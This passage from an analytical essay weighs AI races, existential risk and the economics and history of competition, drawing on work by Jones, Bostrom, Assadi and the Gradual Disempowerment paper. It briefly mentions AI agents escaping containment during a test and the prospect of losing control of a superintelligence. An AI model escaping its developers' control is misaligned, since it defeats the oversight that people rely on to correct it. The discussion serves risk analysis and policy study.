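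They conclude in the 2025 version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it, faster growth adds to the danger, so the paper does not support growing as fast as possible. It is also not an argument against regulation, since stricter safety policy is the main reason a richer society becomes safer in their model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses similar economic models but concludes more cautiously that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

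### What changes when rivals decide

Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from falling as society grows richer. The reason is in the planner's equation, which uses the whole value of the future, V. A company that counts only a tenth of V would tolerate ten times the hazard at the same level of consumption.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much risk a planner should accept for growth. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. The planner stops using AI once a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10% / 1%). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

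The answer depends heavily on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the planner uses AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones called this willingness to gamble surprising, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. With γ = 2, which caps the satisfaction people can get from consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a chance of extinction of about 4%.

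Longer lives can justify larger risks than higher consumption can, because extra years lose their appeal more slowly. Jones also considers a single gamble on permanently faster growth, and his 2025 slides put the acceptable risk at 2% or less for cautious people, but at about 25% if AI also halves the death rate.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, replaces Jones's planner with two rivals. The loser receives only part of the winner's consumption, so the leader may have to use AI for longer than it wants to stay ahead. The table compares the planner with two rivals when the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption and the leader is ahead by 1.8 years of AI use. The figures for γ = 2 follow from Currie's formulas.

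| Preferences | Planner | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 40 years, 33% risk | 139 years, 75% risk |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years, 4% risk | 12.7 years, 12% risk |

With logarithmic utility, a lead of about 3.6 years is enough for the leader to choose what the planner would. Growing wealth eventually ends the race even without such a lead, because rich competitors care less about getting a larger share. This is plausible for companies competing for money, but less so for states that fear domination, since higher consumption does not compensate people for losing their freedom.

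### How much safety is worth buying

A society can spend money on safety without first growing richer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) calculates how much spending would be worthwhile even if only people now alive mattered. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

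If s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Their product is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

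His full model gives a much higher figure. He assumes the disaster would come after ten years, spending could remove at most half the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of output, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. For comparison, the United States lost about 4% of its output while limiting deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

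The case for spending something on safety is strong, but the exact share is uncertain because nobody has measured how much that spending would reduce the risk. Having more time to prepare also lowers the risk. The best policy leaves a risk of 0.78% if the disaster would come after five years, and 0.62% if it would come after 20. Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

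### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom surgery might be immediately fatal but refusing it is also dangerous.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching superintelligence immediately, rather than never, would then raise their life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone is below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 = 40.

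Few people would accept what this calculation implies. It would also approve of killing 97% of people at random so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. And the choice is rarely between now and never, because developers could wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

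| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes two percentage points of risk. But in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, each losing an 80% chance of a very long life, and this loss also comes to two percentage points. The gain from the delay only matches the loss, so a long wait is not worthwhile.

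Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy, but 62 million deaths a year among more than eight billion people is only about 0.75%. Most people now alive are young enough to wait a few years. With 0.75%, his formula gives a delay of about a decade instead of eight months. Changing his other assumptions also changes the result. With a starting risk of 20% and a yearly reduction of 10%, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.

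People disagree partly because they have different things to gain and lose. Old or seriously ill people gain more from an early launch than young, healthy people do. Bostrom leaves out future generations, who could lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a few years' delay. Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

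Bostrom thinks that in many cases developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. But a company a few months ahead could not wait a year without losing its lead, unless its rivals waited too.

### When speed helps

Waiting another year lowers the total risk if it reduces the transition risk by more than the state risk that accumulates during the year. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a year's delay has to reduce a 5% transition risk to about 4.9%. If it is 1% a year, the delay has to reduce the transition risk to about 4%. The case for speed is therefore stronger if war or engineered pandemics already threaten humanity's survival and advanced AI would remove those threats. It is weaker if similar dangers recur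 in every century.

AI may become a source of state risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the hazard of operating a model from the hazard of building a stronger one. Slower development gives existing models more time to cause a disaster. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard persists during a pause. But slower development also gives researchers time to make later models safer.

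In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well. The scenario is more useful for showing when to wait. Early models are so much less dangerous than later ones that the first month of the pause would lower the total risk even if research were only a fiftieth as productive as he assumed. Just before the end of full-speed development, operating the newest model for a month would create a more than 40% risk of catastrophe.

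Bostrom's plan to wait after reaching AGI therefore depends on whether developers can safely contain a system they have not released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, which is a reason to do more of the waiting before AGI. The case for waiting until after AGI is stronger if researchers can learn little about controlling it until they have it. Amodei believes they can learn a great deal from current models.

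The source of the extra speed matters too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns progress across all technologies, including those that protect people. Competition between AI developers specifically speeds up capabilities, sometimes at the expense of safety work. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If these estimates are roughly right and other state risks are near 0.1% a year, even a small loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of arriving a year sooner. In that case, the speed from racing probably adds to the total risk, although faster progress in safety research or pandemic defenses would reduce it.

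## What has competition without coordination done for human welfare?

Speed makes an AI race dangerous, but it has also been one of the main benefits of competition. In 1800 the average newborn could expect to live about 30 years, and more than four in ten children died before the age of five. Life expectancy is now about 73 years, and roughly one child in 25 dies before five. This improvement came as inventors, companies and governments tried to outdo one another and copied whatever worked, without anyone planning it as a whole.

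Most of the gains from competition went to people who were not competing. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got nearly all the rest. Competition therefore benefits outsiders as well as putting their safety at risk. A rule that made AI development safer but delayed a cure for cancer by five years would harm patients who had no part in the race.

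### Firms that compete to invent

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition makes firms more inventive. Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with some market power did the most to advance technology, because their profits paid for research and the hope of a temporary monopoly gave them a reason to do it. If rivals could copy a new drug on the day it went on sale, its price would fall to the cost of making it, and the inventor would never recover the money spent on research.

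Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has a reason not to invent, because a new product replaces profits it already earns. If a monopolist earns 40 a year and would earn 60 with a better product, it gains only 20 by inventing it. A newcomer that took over the market with the same product would gain the full 60. Google may be an example. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google didn't open its own chatbot to the public until 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT threatened its search business. Google also worried that a chatbot would give false answers, so fear for its existing profits was at most part of the reason for the delay.

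Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence that Arrow and Schumpeter were each right about some industries. They measured innovation by counting the patents of 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. They treated an industry as more competitive if its firms had lower profit margins after the cost of capital. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower when competition was weaker or stronger, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

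Their fitted curve for innovation peaks at a margin of about 5%. It implies that the same industry would innovate about 36% less at a margin of 10%, where competition is weak, and about 31% less at 1%, where competition is intense.

Innovation can also change competition, for example by giving one firm a monopoly, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy: the Thatcher-era privatizations, the European single market, and orders from Britain's monopolies regulator. The curve kept its shape. It also did so when they replaced patents with research spending, although the smaller sample left that result statistically insignificant.

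They explain the curve by comparing firms that are level with firms that have fallen behind. In an invented example, a technological leader earns 10, a laggard earns nothing, and stronger competition lowers what two level firms earn.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm when they are level | 4 | 1 |
| Gain to a level firm from pulling ahead | 6 | 9 |
| Gain to a laggard from catching up | 4 | 1 |

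Strong competition gives firms that are level with their rivals more reason to innovate, because they want to escape it. It gives laggards less reason, because catching up would only bring them into a market with low profits. When competition is fierce, level firms innovate so quickly that one soon pulls ahead, and the discouraged laggard stays behind. More industries then end up with a leader and a laggard, and innovation falls overall. Aghion and colleagues confirmed two further predictions of this theory: the average gap between leaders and followers grows with competition, and the curve relating innovation to competition is steeper in industries where firms are closely matched.

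Later research has cast doubt on the shape of the curve. Juan Correa re-examined the same data in 2012 and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, when American patent law changed, and had no clear relation to it afterwards. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relation among American manufacturers. Studies found that competition from Chinese imports raised patenting in Europe but lowered it in the United States. The theory can explain some of these differences, since the effect should depend on how close the firms are, but nobody could use the curve to choose the best number of AI companies.

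The distinction between level firms and laggards is more useful. The leading AI companies are only months apart, so competition should make them innovate faster. But in models of racing, the gain from pulling ahead of a close rival also leads developers to cut corners. Patents measure how much firms invent, not how carefully they do it, so evidence that competition speeds up invention doesn't show that it improves welfare when the invention is dangerous.

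### Why a divided Europe grew rich

States have also competed to innovate. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (Hoffman, 2015) describes western Europe in the year 900 as poor, violent and backward compared with the Muslim Middle East or southern China. By 1914 Europeans controlled, or had once controlled, 84% of the world's land. They already held 35% of it in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had hardly begun outside Britain, so industry cannot fully explain their conquests.

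Hoffman answers that Europe's rulers fought one another constantly for glory and territory, and improved their weapons and armies in the process. Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Each must pay a fixed cost b to go to war, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total resources spent. If they can raise resources equally easily, each spends P/4 and wins half the time, so each expects to gain P/2 − P/4 − b, or P/4 − b. War is worthwhile for both if P is more than 4b. If one ruler finds it three times as costly to raise resources, that ruler expects to gain only P/16 − b and will fight only if P is more than 16b. Evenly matched rulers therefore fight more often, and learn more from fighting, than a dominant empire with weak neighbors.

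War sometimes improved civilian technology too. John Wilkinson's machine for boring cannon, patented in 1774, also made the accurate cylinders that James Watt needed for his steam engines. But even successful rulers wasted much of the value of what they fought over. In the evenly matched case, the two rulers together spend half the value of the prize, plus the fixed costs. Rulers' subjects paid most of this and shared little of the glory.

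Other historians put more weight on freedom than on war. Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that thinkers with unwelcome ideas could move to another state or publish there. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's work, a Dutch printer published his last great book in Leiden in 1638. Rulers also competed for skilled people. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered the refugees land and tax exemptions. Erik Hornung (2014) found that more than a century later textile workshops were more productive in Prussian towns where more refugees had settled.

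No single European ruler could stop an invention or a voyage everywhere. The Ming court ended China's great naval expeditions in the 1430s, and no other Chinese government could continue them. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to back him, but later found support in Spain. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe had this freedom because no later ruler managed to rebuild the Roman Empire.

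*Technological change and the international system* offers some statistical support for the effect of rivalry. It covers two centuries and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states, which it attributes to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by better-equipped rivals. But the data measure adoption rather than welfare, so a government that builds railways to move troops counts as a success whether or not its people live better.

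Political division alone did not make Europe rich. Western Europe was already divided in 900, a time and place Hoffman thinks a time traveler should avoid, and India was divided for much of its history without having an industrial revolution. China under the Song dynasty was mostly united when it developed movable type and early gunpowder weapons, although it faced dangerous enemies to the north. Rivalry gave scholars protectors, but Mokyr argues that division worked in Europe because they also shared a language, exchanged letters across the continent and judged one another's work by common standards.

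### Wartime research in the United States

The Second World War offers more precise evidence of what rivalry between states can do for technology. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the United States set up to develop weapons and medicines for the war. The office signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

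Gross and Sampat compared places and technologies that received a lot of this research with others that received none, for example electronics in one county with electronics in another. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in both groups. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the center of radar research, electronics patenting was ten times its prewar level by 1960.

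Later government money explains only part of the effect. New firms and inventors moved to the places where wartime research had been concentrated, and learned from one another. Gross and Sampat also find more new companies and jobs in related industries. The wartime research program contributed to mass-produced penicillin, radar and early computers, as well as to the atomic bomb, which gave humanity a new way to destroy itself.

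This was a success for rivalry between countries, but hardly for uncoordinated competition between laboratories. Fear of losing the war overcame American scientists' dislike of government funding. The government then chose the problems, placed the contracts and built central laboratories. The New York Times called the program's head, Vannevar Bush, "the czar of research". Senator Harley Kilgore complained that this model favored big companies and a few universities, and slowed development by letting contractors keep patents. The evidence doesn't show that the same money would have achieved less in peacetime. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalizing from the war to other settings.

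### How farmers displaced foragers

Competition can also spread a way of life that makes most people worse off. Farming produces more food per acre than foraging, so it supports more people. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and a fifth of each group can fight, the farmers have 200 fighters against 20. Assadi argues that foragers who met growing farming populations had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone was a farmer.

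Early farmers had more food in total but were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987), Jared Diamond describes skeletons from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up maize farming around 1150. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more tooth defects caused by malnutrition and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Life expectancy at birth appeared to fall from 26 years to 19.

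Skeletons can give a misleading picture of a population's health. Bone lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with many lesions may belong to someone strong enough to survive a long illness, while a weaker person died before any formed. A growing population also has a larger share of children, which lowers the average age at death even if nobody's chances of survival get worse. These problems make the exact figures from Dickson Mounds doubtful. The general decline in health is better supported, because researchers find shorter adults and worse teeth in many early farming societies, though not all.

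Competition for land may not be the only reason people took up farming. A family might have planted crops because it needed more food that year, even with no enemy nearby. The extra food would have let more of its children survive, and their descendants would have needed farming to live. But ancient DNA shows that most of the ancestry of Europe's first farmers came from migrants from what is now Turkey, which fits Assadi's account of one population spreading at the expense of another.

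Assadi argues that farming was not really a mistake, as Diamond's title calls it, because nobody chose it for humanity. Stone Age people could not have coordinated across continents to prevent it. He treats the spread of farming as a precedent for an "evolutionary future", in which competition shapes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

Whether farming was bad overall depends on the period and on how one measures welfare. It eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible, and let hundreds of millions of people live where a few million had lived before. Someone who values a larger population may think that worth a decline in health. But the people whose health declined did not receive these benefits, which came to their descendants thousands of years later.

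### The cost of Europe's rivalry

Europe's competition was also deadly. The sociologist Charles Tilly calculated that the great powers were at war with one another in about 95% of the years of the sixteenth century and 94% in the seventeenth. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. In the twentieth century, rivalries that began largely in Europe led to the First World War, which killed well over ten million people, and the Second, which killed at least sixty million, including deaths in the war in Asia.

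Some of Europe's prosperity came from these deaths. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue in *Gifts of Mars* (2013) that war and the diseases armies carried kept Europe's population down after the Black Death. The survivors had more land each and earned higher wages. Income per person rose, but that is a gain from competition only by a very narrow measure of welfare.

Conquered peoples suffered much of the harm. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 167 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, took a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and then executed him. Hoffman cites demographic research suggesting that the native population could have recovered from the epidemics if the conquest had not disrupted family life, although historians often blame disease for the population's collapse. Many people fled the fighting, and the conquerors forced others to work far from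 home, where they could not feed their families. European traders also shipped about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic.

European rivalry sped up this expansion because each state feared that another would take the land and trade first. Since the competitors got much of the benefit and people with no say in the contest suffered most of the harm, competition would look much better if we averaged welfare over Europeans alone than if we included everyone it affected.

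### When rivalry makes states treat people better or worse

Competition between states has also affected how governments treat their own people. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), argues that technology affects which kinds of state are strongest, and that rivalry pushes states towards those kinds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI, quotes its conclusion that when states compete hard, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

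For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, rivalry favored states that looked after their people. Railways and mass-produced rifles let governments field armies of millions, and the soldiers had to be healthy, able to read and willing to fight. So many British recruits for the Boer War were unfit that the government worried about national decline. In 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals, and the next year it required medical inspections in schools. Philippe Aghion and co-authors found in a 2019 study that countries invested more in primary education when they faced military rivals.

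At other times, rivalry favored states that treated people badly. Muscovy needed cavalry to fight its neighbors, and its rulers bound peasants to the land partly so that the horsemen's estates would have workers. Peter the Great, at war with Sweden, conscripted peasants into the army for life. Russia became a great power while most of its people lost freedom.

An invention that seems harmless can reduce welfare if it helps a harsh government more than a kind one. Suppose a government can spend its next $1 billion on schools and clinics or on weapons. If a healthier, better-educated population would add more to the country's strength than the weapons would, competition favors the schools and clinics. But if a new machine can do the work of soldiers and workers, the same competition favors the weapons, even if nobody in the government has become crueler.

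Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recounts MacInnes's argument that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. Schaeffer wondered whether the argument was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its premises are hard to deny. It is harder to tell whether the selection is strong enough to matter, which requires losing states to disappear or copy the winners before conditions change. Conquest destroyed many states in the nineteenth century but has destroyed hardly any since 1945, so that kind of selection is now weak, although governments can still copy their rivals out of fear.

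*Historical Government* (Heldring, 2025) argues that government developed through innovation and frequent collapse rather than steady progress towards its modern form. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* questions whether foreign competition makes rulers take more from their subjects, since leaders also face rivals at home and try to maximize their resources with or without enemies abroad. If that is right, ending international rivalry would not by itself make governments treat their subjects better.

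Liam Patell, a researcher at GovAI, answered MacInnes at the same workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can leave citizens' welfare intact under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. This may be because two states can watch each other closely and respond in kind, whereas among twenty, a single ruthless state could force the others to follow.

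Patell's result matters for AI because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries. But two rivals won't necessarily reach a stable outcome that protects welfare just because one exists. The Cold War is a mixed precedent. Both superpowers expanded education and health care, and the American government supported civil rights partly because segregation embarrassed it abroad. But the Soviet Union also kept its people poor to pay for an enormous army.

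Weak competition might also be harmful. Robin Hanson, whose work *Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes, argues that cultures now face less pressure to give up practices that reduce human welfare, and could drift into harming themselves catastrophically. He may be right that selection sometimes removes bad customs, but the spread of farming shows that it can also remove good ones.

### Does the record apply to AI?

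Competition mostly produced its best results where law limited it. The law lets a company undercut its rival but not burn down the rival's factory. Patents, which Aghion and colleagues use to measure innovation, are a legal restriction on copying. A British mill owner who refused to employ small children could lose business to one who did, until 1833, when Parliament banned textile mills from employing children under nine. Assadi distinguishes competition that a society sets up for a purpose, as when companies compete for customers, from competition that emerges without anyone choosing it. The wars between European states were the second kind, but much of the evidence in favor of competition concerns the first.

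American AI companies compete under law, but little of that law was written for a technology that could escape its makers' control. No common authority governs the United States and China. Advanced AI could weaken legal limits further if it developed faster than legislators could respond, or if its owner became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

People alive today may also underrate what competition can do, because they live in an unusual period. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer and thinks the restrictions make those countries less competitive. Rich societies can make such choices. If economic growth eventually reached a physical limit while population kept rising, people might return to bare subsistence and lose that freedom. Rapid technological change also helps keep institutions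 varied, because those that suit one technology have little time to spread before the next arrives. If technology stopped changing, whatever competed best could take over completely. Advanced AI might speed up change at first and then bring the physical limit to growth much closer.

Past failures were usually survivable for humanity, though often not for the people caught in them. When a company failed, its customers went elsewhere. West Germany and Japan recovered their prewar output within about a decade of being devastated. Suppose a society tries 100 new technologies, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong. If it can recover from failures, it should expect about one and will enjoy the benefits of the other 99 technologies. If any failure is final, it has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. Many AI failures will be recoverable, and competition may help developers learn from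 them. But humanity might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, or from a seizure of power by someone with a decisive advantage.

The historical record also comes only from survivors. Even if competition in the last century had carried a 50% chance of human extinction, anyone studying that century today would still find that humanity had survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this effect an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argue that it leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can learn from their own survival. Near misses are better evidence because people live to describe them. By most accounts, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships and a fellow officer,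 Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree.

Survivorship bias also distorts the record of smaller disasters. Foragers left no written account of losing their land, and the states that won Europe's wars wrote most of the histories. The fall in child mortality is still real and enormous, but because of this bias, getting through one dangerous century safely is weak evidence about the next.

Finally, ordinary people were useful to those who had power over them. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so competition often gave both a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. The British government of 1906, for example, had a military reason to feed schoolchildren. Carvalho's account of why elites put up with democracy also rests on this dependence on ordinary people. AI that could do nearly all work and fighting would remove much of that dependence.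 People might still have votes, property and the protection of law, but those would depend on rules that a competitor could gain by breaking.

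## Could continued competition make a surviving world worth less?

Even without a sudden catastrophe, rivalry between companies, states and eventually AI systems could lower F, the value of a surviving world as a share of the best feasible future. For example, a society can protect people by law even if it no longer needs their work, but competition may reward whoever abandons that protection. Dafoe's idea of value erosion extends the safety-performance tradeoff to any other value that gets in the way of winning. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

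### How competition could strip away what people value

The blogger Scott Alexander made this worry widely known in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. If the others all do the same, every farm earns nothing again.

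Alexander also imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, who spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Then rats that give up art to find food and breed leave more descendants, until no artists remain. He thinks four things have protected people from this fate so far: spare resources, the physical limits of human bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Technology can weaken these protections. For example, even a cruel slave owner had to let people eat and sleep, but a machine that does the same work needs no sleep.

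Robin Hanson expects the spare resources to run out. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would grow to about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth must eventually slow, and people could then return to subsistence. This could happen quickly if minds were software. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. If an em can earn $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, making more copies is profitable until wages fall close to $1.

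Bostrom suggested in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such minds might give up humor, music and romance to stay competitive. These may have evolved partly as laborious ways to show off one's abilities, and they would lose that purpose if minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them. Minds might also replace one mental function after another with standard modules that did the job better, until nothing conscious was left to enjoy an economy that could still be growing.

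Competition in space could reward waste as well as overwork. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models colonists who race for unclaimed territory. Those who use up most of a star system's resources to launch faster ships reach the next system first, so the most wasteful colonists come to dominate the frontier.

All of this is speculative, and societies have recovered from harsh periods before. But an evolutionary future might be permanent. Technology could stop changing, and Assadi points out that competition might also change what people or their successors want. Even if they later gained the power to choose their future, they would choose with values that competition had altered.

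### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without an AI rebellion, a coup or any change in the law. Companies and governments have a selfish reason to look after people because they need people's work. AI would take over that work, and would also make and pass on much of the culture that people now create and share.

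Suppose a company replaces its managers with AI and can then make decisions in minutes instead of weeks. Its rivals lose business if they insist on human approval, so they replace their managers too. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, much as some oil states rely more on oil revenue than on taxpayers, so it has less to fear from a strike. The companies use their new wealth to lobby for rules that make further automation easier. Each decision to hand over a task may be voluntary and sensible, but together these decisions leave people with little influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition might bring about this automation whether or not it makes people better off in the long run.

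One objection is that people who lose their jobs need not lose their influence if AI does what they want. In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard do none of the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their love for their children. AI systems could work for people in the same way. Carlsmith is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines, but he does not think this settles whether human values can compete.

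His reply works best for people who own property. Someone with no savings cannot hire many AI systems, and a vote helps only while elections still decide who governs. Voters could demand a share of the income from AI, but they would be wise to secure it while politicians and employers still need them. Owners would also be under pressure to hand over decisions, since one who wants her AI to consult her before every large decision may lose to one who lets it act alone. The disempowerment argument therefore applies even to obedient AI, but only if laws fail to limit the handover, which is more likely between rival states than inside a well-governed one.

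### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive edge but do long-term harm. But it would have to last, since even a million years is only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

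Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They caught cheats themselves. States also cooperated to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?*, describes an even looser arrangement, a moral code whose followers favor others who follow it. If the code spread widely enough, it could coordinate the world without a central ruler.

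Rivals often fail to reach agreements because they hide their strength from each other or cannot trust each other's promises. Technology could help with both problems. Each side could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it cheated, or the two could jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. But whoever builds the robots might cheat too. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked sound but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi therefore thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favor honesty over deception.

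A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement, because a community that nobody could conquer could live as it liked. The Andaman Islanders remained foragers long after farmers had displaced foragers on the continents, because farmers could not reach them for most of that time. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach and protect them in a similar way.

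If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these three conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi does not give any numbers, and choosing them is a matter of judgment. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* quotes Bostrom's belief that Earth-based life will "more likely than not" end up under a single highest decision-maker, which could be a world government. Someone who roughly agrees might put the three probabilities at 40%, 60% and 50%. Multiplying them gives 12%, or about 11% after allowing for a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

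Assadi uses the formula to show that only someone very confident about the future can dismiss the possibility. Being 99% sure of a lasting world government would bring the result down to 1%. But being about 79% sure of each condition in turn, a less extreme view, would do the same. The formula also assumes that competition without any of the three conditions always leads to an evolutionary future. If it did so only 70% of the time, the 12% would fall to about 8%.

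Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that almost nobody would have chosen and leaves open how good it would be, so the result is not the probability of a bad future. He also suspects that people can do little to prevent an evolutionary future, since the worry is greatest if competition matters more than anyone's decisions. The most obvious remedy, a world government, could become a tyranny.

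### Bad for everyone, or bad for good values?

Alexander's fish farmers all want clean water and would all gain from an enforceable agreement. Carlsmith calls cases like this, and arms races, negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. He is optimistic that better technology for making and checking promises will prevent many such cases, because nobody wants the bad result.

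The rats may be different, because those that gave up art may never have cared about it. If so, they have lost nothing and have no reason to bargain. An agreement can save the fish farms, but it may not protect good values from rivals who are happy to win without them. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate these two problems clearly enough.

Whether good values would lose such a contest depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano discussed in a 2019 essay. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for others and so keep their share of power. Suppose one AI wants to create happy lives and another wants to make paperclips. Both need energy, computers and protection from attack first. On this view, caring about happiness is no handicap, because the AI that cares about it can do everything the other does until it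 is time to use the resources.

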